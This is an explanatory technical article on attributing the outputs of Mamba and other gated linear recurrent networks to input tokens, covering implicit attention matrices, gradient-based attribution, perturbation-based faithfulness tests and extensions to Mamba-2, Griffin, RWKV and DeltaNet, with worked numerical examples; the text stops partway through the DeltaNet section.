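# Attributing the outputs of Mamba and other gated linear recurrent networks to input tokens: implicit attention matrices and relevance propagation

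## What is token attribution, and why is it hard for a selective state-space model?

Mamba is a neural network architecture for sequences such as text, audio and DNA. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced it as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer stores data for every earlier token (a word or a piece of a word) and uses attention to compare the current token with all of them. Mamba instead carries forward a state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't grow with the text. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a transformer's grows with the square of the length. Such layers are now widely used. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several large hybrid models that combine them with attention and match pure transformers with less computation.

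Token attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed to one chosen output of the model. People use these scores to check which passage an answer is based on, or whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore. "Contributed" can be defined in two ways. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, count a token as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. The two definitions can give the same token different scores, as an example below shows.

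*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. The researchers trained a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then used six attribution methods to explain the same prediction, for a negative sentence that begins "at least one scene is so disgusting". All six gave "disgusting" a positive score, but the explanations differed. The researchers' own method put most of the weight on "so" and "disgusting", while the methods based on plain gradients spread theirs noisily over the sentence.

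These methods usually explain a logit, the raw score a model computes for each class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Logits of 3 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" become probabilities of about 98% and 2%. A logit is more convenient to explain than a probability because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. A language model that predicts the next token computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

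### The attention matrix as a starting point

In a transformer there is an obvious first place to look. Each attention layer computes a table

α = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k),

where Q and K hold a "query" and a "key" vector for each token and d_k is the length of a key. Softmax makes every row non-negative with a sum of 1. The entry in row i and column j is the weight with which token j's "value" vector enters the layer's output at position i. The model computes this table anyway, so reading it costs nothing, while measuring the effect of removing tokens takes a fresh run of the model for every removal.

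The table of attention weights is a poor explanation by itself. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show one reason. A transformer layer has many attention heads, each with its own table, and some tables are more useful than others. When a language model was asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report, one head put high weights on the three field-goal distances, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated text. Averaging over heads mixes the useful tables with the useless ones, so their method learns how much to rely on each head. Its attributions are about as good as those from many removals.

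Attention weights gave transformer researchers something to correct and refine. Mamba has no such table of weights. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) write in *LaTIM* that the architecture lacks an explicit mechanism that would reveal where it is "attending".

### The selective scan

What Mamba has in place of attention is the selective scan. In words: at every token the layer shrinks the current state by some factor, adds a term for the new token, and then takes a weighted sum of the state as its output. In symbols, for one channel (one coordinate of the token's vector),

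h_t = Ā_t h_(t-1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the state, and y_t is the output. The state starts at zero. It consists of N numbers per channel, each with its own decay, and these numbers do not mix with one another from step to step. The coefficients are

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B̄_t = Δ_t B_t.

A is negative and the step size Δ_t is positive, so every decay in Ā_t lies between 0 and 1. For B̄_t, Gu and Dao print the "zero-order hold" rule from control theory, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses the simpler Δ_t B_t. With A = −1 and B_t = 1, the two formulas give similar values at Δ_t = 0.1 (0.095 for the printed rule and 0.1 for the code), but at Δ_t = 1 they give 0.63 and 1. Attributions for a released model therefore need to be computed with the code's formula.

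A is fixed after training. The layer computes the other three quantities, the selection parameters Δ_t, B_t and C_t, at each position from all the channels of the current token's vector. It then runs the recurrence separately in each channel. Because A is fixed, the decay Ā_t varies from token to token only through Δ_t.

Δ_t controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the current token is written into it. With A = −1 again, if Δ_t = 0.1, the state keeps about 90% of its old value and the new input is multiplied by 0.1 (times B_t). If Δ_t = 3, the state keeps 5% and the factor is 3. A large step size therefore nearly erases the state and writes the current token into it, whereas a small one skips the token, which is useful for fillers such as "um".

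Much of the model's ability comes from this dependence on the token. Gu and Dao tested it on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler scattered randomly among them. A Mamba block with the selective scan reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the same block with an older scan whose coefficients are the same at every position.

### The rest of the block

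The scan is one step inside a larger unit, the Mamba block, and a model stacks dozens of these blocks. Following the description by Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, a block processes its input in this order:

1. Linear projections map each token's vector to two wider vectors, one for the main branch and one for the gate.
2. On the main branch, a short convolution replaces each position's value with a weighted sum of that value and the values at the few positions just before it.
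3. The SiLU activation multiplies each value x by σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero.
4. The selective scan runs over the result. In practice its output also includes a direct term, D x_t with a learned constant D, which bypasses the state.
5. The gate multiplies the scan's output, element by element, by the second branch after that branch has passed through its own SiLU.
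6. A final linear projection brings the vector back to its original width, and a residual connection adds the block's input to it.

Only the convolution and the scan move information between positions. Because the convolution comes first, what the scan treats as the current token is a blend of a few neighbouring tokens, and the selection parameters are computed from that blend. From the second block onward, the vector at position t can contain information from every token up to t. A score for a position inside the network therefore can't be read directly as a score for the input token at that position.

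Later versions change parts of this design. Mamba-2 computes its selection parameters directly from the block's input, and Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can work without the short convolution.

### Two ways in which a token's influence gets lost

The first problem is that the state holds earlier tokens only as a mixture. Suppose the state is a single number and the decay is 0.5. One text adds 2 and then 1, which leaves 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Another adds 0 and then 2, which also leaves 2. If the two texts continue in the same way, everything the scan computes from then on is the same for both. The state alone therefore doesn't show how much each token contributed. Finding this out requires the coefficients of every step, which Ali and colleagues showed can be arranged into an implicit attention matrix.

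The second problem is harder. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) describes two pathways from each input of the scan in VMamba, a Mamba-based image model. On the content pathway, the input enters the state as x_t. On the selection pathway, it determines Δ_t, B_t and C_t, which control how much of the past the state keeps, how strongly the input itself enters and what the layer reads out.

A token can have a strong effect as control while adding no content. In another invented example, the state of one channel is 2 when a token arrives whose value in that channel is x_t = 0, but whose other channels produce a step size of 3. With A = −1, the state drops to about 0.1, whereas a step size of 0.1 would have left it at about 1.8. A method that counts only what each token puts into the state would score this token at zero, even though it erased 95% of what the earlier tokens had left there. Whether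 the token should get a large score, and with which sign, depends on whether attribution is supposed to include control. The word "so" in the film review could plausibly act as a bit of negative content or as a signal that changes how the scan treats "disgusting", and a heatmap with one colour per word does not distinguish the two.

### Gradient times input

Gradient times input is a simple method that treats the whole network as a single function, so it doesn't need to trace pathways through it. It multiplies each input value by the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to that value. For a linear function, this gives the right split. For example, if the logit is 3x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the logit of 4.

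Each text token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The method computes a product for each coordinate, then takes an extra step to combine the products into one score per token, as *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) does for translation models.

A derivative alone does not show what the input contributes, which is why the method multiplies it by the input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observe that a derivative shows which change would make an image look more or less like a car to the classifier, rather than what in the image already makes it look like one. Even with the multiplication, the method is exact only for linear functions, and Mamba is far from linear. It multiplies a token's content by step sizes, weights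 and gates that the same token helped to set, so the scores generally fail to add up to the logit. This breaks the conservation rule that relevance propagation relies on. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use gradient times input both as a baseline and as the starting point for their corrections.

### Faithfulness and the perturbation test

Attribution methods can disagree, so we need a standard for choosing between them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the film review, a heatmap that highlights "so disgusting" is plausible, but it may not be faithful. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will believe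 it.

Samek and colleagues illustrate the gap with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible but does not show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The better heatmap highlights, among other things, an empty area on the left where an 8 would have a stroke, so people judging by eye alone might well rate it lower.

Their alternative is the perturbation test, which evaluates an attribution method using the model's output instead of human judgment. In their version, the method ranks the regions of an image by relevance score. The experimenters then overwrite the regions with random values, most relevant first (MoRF), and record the classifier's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the classifier's score should fall steeply at the start.

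Work on Mamba mostly uses a two-sided form. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also run the removal in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), where a faithful ranking should leave the logit nearly untouched for as long as possible. They remove the input in steps of 10% until nothing is left, and follow the logit of the class that the model originally predicted. The result is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

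ΔA_F = (area under the LeRF curve) − (area under the MoRF curve).

Higher is better, a random ranking scores about zero on average, and a ranking that is exactly backwards scores below zero.

Suppose a model classifies the four-token input "scene is so disgusting". The token "disgusting" adds 4 to the logit for "negative", "scene" adds 0.5 and "is" adds nothing. The token "so" adds 1.5, but only when "disgusting" is present. The logit for the full input is therefore 6. Attribution method P ranks the tokens "disgusting", "so", "scene", "is", while method Q ranks them "scene", "disgusting", "is", "so".

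| Tokens removed | P, MoRF | P, LeRF | Q, MoRF | Q, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 1.000 | 4.625 | 2.125 | 3.125 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines and giving each step a width of one quarter. Method P gets ΔA_F = 4.625 − 1.000 = 3.625 and method Q gets 3.125 − 2.125 = 1.000, so P does better on this test.

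The example also shows two limits of the test. Removing "so" lowers the output by 1.5 while "disgusting" is present but has no effect once "disgusting" is gone, so no single score for "so" can predict its effect in both cases. The test also uses only the order of the scores. If P's scores had been 100, 3, 2 and 1, its ΔA_F would still be 3.625, even though those scores badly misstate the tokens' shares.

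Real experiments also require choosing what to put in place of the removed part. A sentence with holes or an image with grey squares may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may be poor evidence of how it handled the original. Kakati and Puhan ran the same attribution maps through the test twice, once filling removed pixels with the mean colour and once with a blurred copy of the image. Their method had a clear lead over MambaLRP with the mean colour but not with the blurred copy.

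## How can the selective scan be written as an attention matrix?

To separate the tokens that the state has blended together, Ali and colleagues unroll the recurrence: they substitute each step into the next until only the inputs remain. For one channel whose state starts at zero, the first three steps give

h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

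Each input enters once, multiplied by its own B̄, and every later step multiplies it by that step's decay. Multiplying the state by C_i gives the output, so

y_i = α_i1 x_1 + α_i2 x_2 + … + α_ii x_i, with α_ij = C_i (Ā_i ⋯ Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j.

When j = i, there are no decays to multiply, so the entry is C_i B̄_i. Entries for tokens after position i are zero because the scan hasn't reached them yet. For all positions together, the scan is y = αx, where α is the implicit attention matrix. It is square, with one row per output, one column per input and zeros above the diagonal.

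The matrix leaves out the direct term D x_i, which bypasses the state. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) writes that term as a separate skip connection beside the attention-like sum. Adding D to every diagonal entry of α has the same effect.

The formula also assumes that the starting state is zero. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, gives the closed form for any starting state h_0, which adds Ā_i ⋯ Ā_1 h_0 to the state at position i. This term is needed when a program reads a long text in pieces and carries the state from one piece to the next. It combines the contributions of all the tokens in the earlier pieces, and separating them requires the coefficients from those pieces too.

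### A three-token example

Take a channel with a state of size 1 and the inputs x = (2, 1, −1). Let the decays be Ā_2 = 0.5 and Ā_3 = 0.9, the input weights B̄ = (1, 0.2, 1), and the readout weight at the last position C_3 = 2. Row 3 of the matrix then explains the output y_3:

| Token | Input x_j | Weight α_3j | Contribution α_3j x_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
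| 3 | −1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −2 |

The contributions add up to y_3 = 0.16. Running the recurrence gives the same number: h_1 = 2, h_2 = 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, h_3 = 0.9 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.08, and y_3 = 2 × 0.08 = 0.16.

The output, 0.16, is smaller in magnitude than any of the three contributions because those of tokens 1 and 3 nearly cancel. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that little had happened in this channel. Expressing the contributions as shares of the output doesn't help, since the shares are 1,125%, 225% and −1,250%.

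The tokens' relative weights also differ from their relative contributions. Token 1 has less than half the weight of token 3, yet its contribution is almost as large, because its input is twice as large. A heatmap of α alone leaves out the inputs, just as a heatmap of a transformer's attention weights leaves out the value vectors.

### Query, key and accumulated decay

The layer computes C_i from the token at the output position, so it plays the part of a query. B̄_j = Δ_j B_j comes from the token at the input position and plays the part of a key, while x_j is the value. The product of decays has no counterpart in standard attention. Because Ā_k = exp(Δ_k A), multiplying decays amounts to adding step sizes:

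Ā_i ⋯ Ā_(j+1) = exp(A (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i)).

With A = −1, ten tokens with a step size of 0.1 together reduce the contribution of earlier tokens to about 37% of its previous value. A single token with a large step size can reduce it to nearly zero, however well the query and the key match.

The 2025 conference version of the paper is the better source for implementing this formula, because it corrects an error in the 2024 preprint. When Ali and colleagues wrote the entry in terms of step sizes in the preprint, they put A outside the exponential instead of inside it. They also called the scan a variant of "causal self-attention" in the preprint and changed this to "causal linear attention" in the conference version, which is more accurate because the scan has no softmax.

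Both versions then simplify the formula, which makes it easier to read but inexact. The layer computes each step size with the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. Ali and colleagues replace it with ReLU, which is zero for every negative z. A token with a negative z then has a key of zero and causes no decay, so the scan skips it completely. With softplus, the scan skips such a token only partially. At z = 0, softplus gives a step size of 0.69 where ReLU gives 0, so the simplified formula is unsuitable for computing scores.

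The decay depends on every token between j and i, whereas a transformer computes the score for a query and a key from those two alone. Ali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task they call "count in row": for a string of zeros and ones, output at each position how many ones in a row end there. For 1, 1, 0, 1 the answer is 1, 2, 0, 1. An idealised scan solves this with Ā_t = x_t and the other coefficients set to 1, since every zero then wipes the state. (In a real Mamba layer the decay can approach 0 and 1 but not reach them.)

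They also prove that a single attention head can't solve the task, but their proof is for a head without positional information. At the last token, such a head must produce the same output for 0, 1, 1 as for 1, 0, 1, although the right answers are 2 and 1. Real transformers do have positional information, so the proof is weak evidence about them.

### Negative weights and rows that don't sum to one

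Because softmax weights are non-negative and sum to 1, a transformer's attention layer outputs a weighted average of the value vectors. For the values 2, 1 and −1, the average always lies between −1 and 2.

The scan's weights have no such bounds. Row 3 of the example sums to 3.26, so three inputs of 1 with the same coefficients would give an output of 3.26. Changing C_3 from 2 to −2 would make every weight in the row negative. A contribution is negative when either the weight or the input is negative, but not both, so the sign of α_ij alone doesn't determine whether token j pushed the output up or down.

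The lack of normalisation apparently doesn't make the scan a worse kind of attention when it is used as a layer in a model. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) tried dividing each row by its sum in Mamba-2, which also requires keeping the entries positive, and found too little improvement to adopt it. The lack of normalisation is more awkward for attribution, because methods made for transformers are designed for non-negative weights on a common scale.

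It also affects visual comparisons of the two architectures. Ali and colleagues plotted the matrices of a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model next to the attention matrices of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection, and did the same for two image models. The patterns looked similar, and in both architectures the links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. But before plotting, they took the absolute values of the Mamba entries and rescaled them, which removed the signs and the original scale. The plots can therefore only show similarity in where the large entries lie.

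### How many matrices there are

The example has a state of one number. In a real channel the state has N numbers with separate decays, and the entry is a sum over them:

α_ij = Σ_m C_i[m] (Ā_i[m] ⋯ Ā_(j+1)[m]) B̄_j[m], for m from 1 to N.

Each channel has a matrix of this kind. Ali and colleagues compare Vim-Tiny, a small Mamba-based image model with 384 channels per layer, with DeiT-Tiny, a transformer with 3 attention heads per layer. Vim-Tiny therefore has 128 times as many attention matrices per layer. Counting the N terms of the sum as separate matrices raises the ratio to 128 × N, which is about 2,000 for Mamba's usual state size of 16. The ratio of 128 is more useful for attribution because the layer adds up the N terms before producing its output.

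Even without the factor N, there are too many matrices to look through. Pitorro and Treviso give the example of a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024, which produces at least 49,000 matrices for a single text.

These matrices are far from independent, however. Dao and Gu point out that all channels of a Mamba layer share the same B and C, so the layer's matrices differ only through A and the step sizes. In attention terms, the layer has one set of queries and keys and many sets of values.

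The size of the state also limits what the matrix can look like, a limit softmax attention doesn't have. In the example, the weights on tokens 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.36, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Every later output will contain the two tokens in that same ratio, because no later step can treat them differently once they have merged into one number. A state of N numbers can hold N different blends, and each output can combine them differently. Dao and Gu prove that, in general, a scan with state size N is identical to multiplication by a matrix in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, meaning at most N independent rows.

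The number of entries in a full matrix is the square of the text's length, so computing all of them gives up Mamba's main advantage. But explaining a single output of the layer takes only one row. Ali and colleagues describe a shortcut that starts at the last token and works backwards, multiplying a running product by one more decay at each step. In the example, this product is 1, then 0.9, then 0.45. With the shortcut, the work for a row grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square.

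### Exact for one input, but not linear

Once the model has processed an input, the step sizes, input weights and readout weights are known numbers, and y = αx holds exactly, apart from rounding. The equation covers only the scan, where x is the input after the convolution and y is the output before the gate.

The scan is still not a linear model, because α changes with the input. Suppose the value of token 2 in the example rises from 1 to 2. If α stayed the same, y_3 would rise by 0.36, to 0.52. But the layer also computes a new step size from the changed token. If this step size doubles and all other coefficients stay the same, Ā_2 = exp(Δ_2 A) becomes 0.5² = 0.25 and B̄_2 = Δ_2 B_2 becomes 0.4. Row 3 is then (0.45, 0.72, 2), the contributions are 0.9, 1.44 and −2, and y_3 is 0.34 rather than 0.52.

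The output has risen by only half the amount calculated from the old matrix. Token 1's contribution has fallen from 1.8 to 0.9, although token 1 hasn't changed. So the contributions are exact for one run, but they don't predict the effect of editing or removing a token, and a token's contribution doesn't include the effect it has by changing α.

Matching the output exactly is also weaker evidence for a row of weights than it sounds, because infinitely many rows do so. For the input (2, 1, −1), the row (1.9, −1.64, 2) gives 0.16, just as (0.9, 0.36, 2) does. The reason to prefer (0.9, 0.36, 2) is that its entries are the factors by which the recurrence multiplies each input on its way to the output. They are also the derivatives of y_3 with respect to the three inputs if one holds the selection parameters constant.

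### Fixed mixing in earlier state-space models

In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) call a layer attention only if its mixing weights depend on the data. They note that, near a given input, a matrix can always approximate a layer that mixes tokens, so having a matrix isn't enough to make a layer attention.

Most state-space models before Mamba fail this condition. S4, an influential model from 2021, uses the same Ā, B̄ and C at every position, so the entry becomes

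α_ij = C Ā^(i−j) B̄,

which depends only on the distance between the two tokens. With Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = C = 1, row 3 is (0.25, 0.5, 1) for every text. The contributions still vary, because the inputs do, but a picture of the weights would be the same whatever the model was reading.

Ali and colleagues prove that S4 and its relatives DSS and S5 have fixed mixing of this kind. GSS and Hyena combine fixed mixing with a data-dependent gate. A gate applied after the mixing can scale a whole row, but it can't change the tokens' relative weights within that row. Among the models they examine, only the selective scan has input-dependent weights between different tokens.

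Fixed mixing would explain why the older scan did poorly at selective copying, since weights that depend only on distance can't single out tokens scattered at random. Ali and colleagues also suggest that input-dependent mixing is crucial for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They base this on other researchers' findings that Mamba was the first state-space model to match transformers at in-context learning. Their suggestion is still a hypothesis, since Mamba differs from its predecessors in other ways too.

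### Mamba-2 and linear attention

Mamba's matrix is harder to interpret than the terms "query, key and decay" suggest, because each of the N state numbers decays separately. Suppose N = 2, B̄_j = (1, 1), the readout weights are always (1, −1), and the two state numbers decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 at every step. The weight of token j then rises from 1 − 1 = 0 at its own position to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 one step later and 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 two steps later, even though both state numbers are shrinking.

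Mamba-2 rules this out by giving all N numbers the same decay, a_t. The decay then comes out of the sum, and what remains is an ordinary dot product of a query and a key:

α_ij = (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) (C_i · B̄_j).

In matrix form this is α = L ∘ (C B̄ᵀ), where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask L has entries L_(i,j) = a_i ⋯ a_(j+1) below the diagonal, ones on the diagonal, and zeros above it. With the B̄_j and readout weights from the earlier example, a shared decay keeps the weight at zero at every distance.

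Dao and Gu's central observation is that this is the formula for masked linear attention. Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Its output at position i is the sum of (q_i · k_j) v_j over the earlier tokens, where q, k and v are the query, key and value. Without a softmax, one can move q_i outside the sum, so the layer needs to store only a running total of the products of keys and values, which is a recurrent state.

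If every a_t equals 1, L is the causal mask, with ones on and below the diagonal, and the Mamba-2 scan is causal linear attention. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) describes Mamba-2 as linear attention with a learnable causal mask. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) writes the Mamba-2 output in the same form and notes that Mamba makes older context fade instead of normalising the weights to sum to 1, as softmax attention does.

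Mamba-2's own software computes parts of the attention matrix, so the matrix is more than a tool for interpretation. Dao and Gu's algorithm splits the sequence into chunks, computes the matrix within each chunk and passes a state from one chunk to the next. They chose this design because graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly, though the model is slightly less expressive than one with a separate decay for each state number. Rochau shows that models with separate decays, such as the original Mamba, are still linked to unnormalised linear attention, but each state number may need its own mask.

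Mamba-2 also has far fewer matrices, because its channels are grouped into heads, usually of 64 or 128, and all the channels in a head share one matrix. A layer with 2,048 channels and heads of 64 has 32 matrices instead of 2,048. Pitorro and Treviso consider this an improvement but add that it still doesn't provide a way to get a single map for a layer or for a whole text.

Mamba-3 keeps the masked form with a richer mask. In the recurrence that Lahoti and colleagues give for it, each token enters the state twice, once at its own step and once at the next. A number λ_t between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the data, sets the split. Unrolling that recurrence gives, for j < i,

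α_ij = (C_i · B_j) (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) [λ_j Δ_j + (1 − λ_(j+1)) Δ_(j+1)].

This formula omits a rotation of B and C that Mamba-3 adds to help it track changing conditions, such as whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. If λ = 1 everywhere, the bracket reduces to Δ_j and the formula becomes Mamba-2's. Otherwise, the next token's step size also affects how strongly the scan stores token j.

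## How are the rest of the block and other recurrent networks included?

The implicit attention matrix describes the scan exactly, but it leaves out the convolution and activation before the scan and the gate after it. Column j of α therefore weights a mix of tokens rather than token j alone, and row i lacks the gate's factor, which can reduce the channel's output to almost zero. At ICLR 2025, Wolf and colleagues presented a matrix that includes these steps, along with versions for other recurrent networks.

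### The full-block matrix

Once the model has processed an input, each step in the block amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Take one channel of the main branch, with its values at all positions in a vector x:

1. The convolution gives Mx. Each row of M holds a copy of the filter, shifted one place to the right of the copy in the row above.
2. SiLU multiplies each value u of Mx by σ(u). With these factors on the diagonal of a matrix Z, the result is ZMx.
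3. The scan gives αZMx.
4. The gate multiplies the result at each position by one number. With these numbers on the diagonal of W′, the output is W′αZMx.

The full-block matrix is therefore

H = W′ α Z M, with entries H_ij = W′_ii Σ_k α_ik Z_kk M_kj.

The sum runs over the positions k whose blend contains token j.

In the earlier three-token example, row 3 of the scan matrix was (0.9, 0.36, 2). Suppose the convolution has a two-tap filter that adds half of the current value to half of the previous one. Suppose also that the channel's value before the convolution is 2 at every position, and that the gate at position 3 is 0.1. The blends are then 1, 2 and 2 (nothing precedes the first token), and the factors σ(u) are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.88. Row 3 changes as follows when the steps are added one by one:

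| Weight of | Scan only (α) | With convolution (αM) | With activation (αZM) | With gate (W′αZM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.36 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Token 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The scan matrix alone gives token 2 the smallest weight, but adding the convolution gives it the largest. Token 2 gets 0.5 × 0.36 through its own position and 0.5 × 2 through the next one, where it makes up half of the blend. Multiplying the last column by the inputs of 2 gives an output of 0.48, the same as running the steps one after another.

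The gate only scales the row, so it matters mainly when someone combines channels. A channel with a gate of 0.1 should count a twentieth as much as one with a gate of 2. The gate can also be slightly negative, since SiLU goes down to about −0.28, and a negative gate flips the sign of the row.

H holds the gate and the factors in Z fixed, just as α holds the selection parameters fixed, although all of them depend on the tokens. It divides the gated output among the tokens that entered the scan and assigns no credit to the token at position i for setting the gate. H is also not the derivative of the block. At u = 1, for example, Z contains 0.73, while the slope of SiLU is 0.93.

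Wolf and colleagues also omit the linear layers at the block's entrance and exit because these layers mix channels, not tokens. But the final projection also sets how much each channel counts. If it multiplies one channel by 1 and an identical one by −1, the two cancel, although their matrices suggest two strong effects. The formula also omits biases. A bias in the convolution adds a constant that belongs to no token to every blend, so the tokens' contributions no longer add up to the full output. The scan's direct term is missing as well, unless α already includes it.

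### Which components matter

To find out how much each component contributes, Wolf and colleagues removed them in turn and tested the resulting heatmaps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of images in which people have outlined the main object. They used the Vim-Small model and made the heatmaps with Mamba-Attribution, which combines the matrices with gradients. The main measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the heatmap's mask and the human outline divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background.

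The full matrix scored 62.51%. Leaving out SiLU made almost no difference (62.41%). This is plausible, because SiLU only multiplies each blend by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't move weight between positions or change its sign. The convolution and the gate matter far more:

| mIoU (%) | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 53.19 (scan only) | 55.78 |
| With gate | 50.64 | 62.51 |

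Surprisingly, the matrix without the convolution does worse than the scan alone, even though it includes more of the block. Adding the gate raises the score by 6.7 points when the matrix includes the convolution but lowers it by 2.6 points when it doesn't. The scan-only matrix also lacks SiLU, but that probably explains little of the difference. So including more of the block doesn't necessarily improve a partial matrix, because the value of each component depends on which others are already included.

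Wolf and colleagues don't discuss this reversal. One possible explanation is that filters can have negative taps, so a matrix without M gives some of those channels' weights the wrong sign. The scan-only matrices treat all channels alike, so these errors may partly average out. Adding the gate enlarges the channels that the block uses most at that position, along with their errors. Nobody seems to have tested this guess, and the reversal could be partly an artefact. The 2024 version of Mamba-Attribution also uses only the scan, yet it scores 54.24% in the same paper's main comparison instead of 53.19%. This unexplained one-point gap makes a difference of 2.6 points less convincing, although pixel accuracy and average precision show the same reversal.

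The test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a heatmap can score well by matching the object's outline, whatever the model actually used. Wolf and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the matrices. A smoother heatmap may fill an outline better without being more faithful, so the 12 points lost by dropping only the convolution may overstate its importance. The evidence for the gate is better, since including it consistently improved results in perturbation tests on film reviews with RWKV, another recurrent network.

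### Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV

Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step after the gate, which divides a group of channels at each position by their typical size. This becomes one more diagonal matrix on the left:

H = N W′ α Z M.

The step is RMS normalisation, so the typical size should be the root mean square of the values. Wolf and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the mean first, which gives the standard deviation instead. For two channels with values 3 and 1, the root mean square is 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1, so the choice changes the weights by a factor of more than two. This factor is the same for every token within a row, so it only affects comparisons between positions, groups or layers.

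Griffin, a language model from Google DeepMind, alternates local attention with a recurrence in which each channel's state is a single number:

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + √(1 − a_t²) i_t x_t.

The model computes the decay a_t and the input gate i_t from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1. Unrolling the recurrence gives

α_ij = (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) √(1 − a_j²) i_j,

and the full matrix is H = W′ α M, where W′ uses the GeLU activation, a close relative of SiLU. There is no Z because Griffin has no activation between the convolution and the recurrence. The square root ties forgetting to writing. A decay of 0.9 goes with an input factor of 0.44, and a decay of 0.5 with 0.87. There is also no readout weight C_i, so the later token has no query with which to favour one earlier token over another.

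The version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues treat is closer to softmax attention, because each channel outputs a weighted average of the values. The weights are

α_ij = exp(k_j − (i − 1 − j) w) / D_i for j < i, and α_ii = exp(u + k_i) / D_i.

Here k_j is the token's key in that channel, w is a learned decay rate, u is a learned bonus for the current token, and D_i is the sum of the numerators in the row. The matrix formula in the paper has some indices swapped, so the one here follows from the paper's definition of the average. Suppose e^k is 4, 1 and 1 for three tokens, u = 0, and the decay halves a weight at each step. The numerators in row 3 are then 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A gate computed from the current token scales the row, which gives H = W′α.

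RWKV has no convolution, but it mixes each token with the previous one (a "token shift") before computing keys, values and gates. Wolf and colleagues keep the shift for the keys and the gate but ignore it for the values. The shift is in effect a two-tap filter, and in the example above a filter of this kind changed which token had the largest weight. Dropping the convolution made Mamba's heatmaps worse, so ignoring the shift could also do significant harm to RWKV's. The shift can be included for the values by adding another matrix like M before the projection that mixes channels.

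RetNet and HGRN fit the same pattern. RetNet becomes GR, where R is its own attention-like matrix with a fixed decay and G combines the gate with the normalisation. HGRN has a gated recurrence with a diagonal matrix on each side, one for the gate and one for the activation.

### Delta-rule networks

In all these recurrences each number in the state decays separately. DeltaNet and its relatives work differently. DeltaNet's state is a matrix S_t that stores values under keys. Where plain linear attention would simply add the new pair, DeltaNet first reads out what the state already holds under the new key and then replaces a fraction β_t of it with the new value. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, write this as

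S_t = S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

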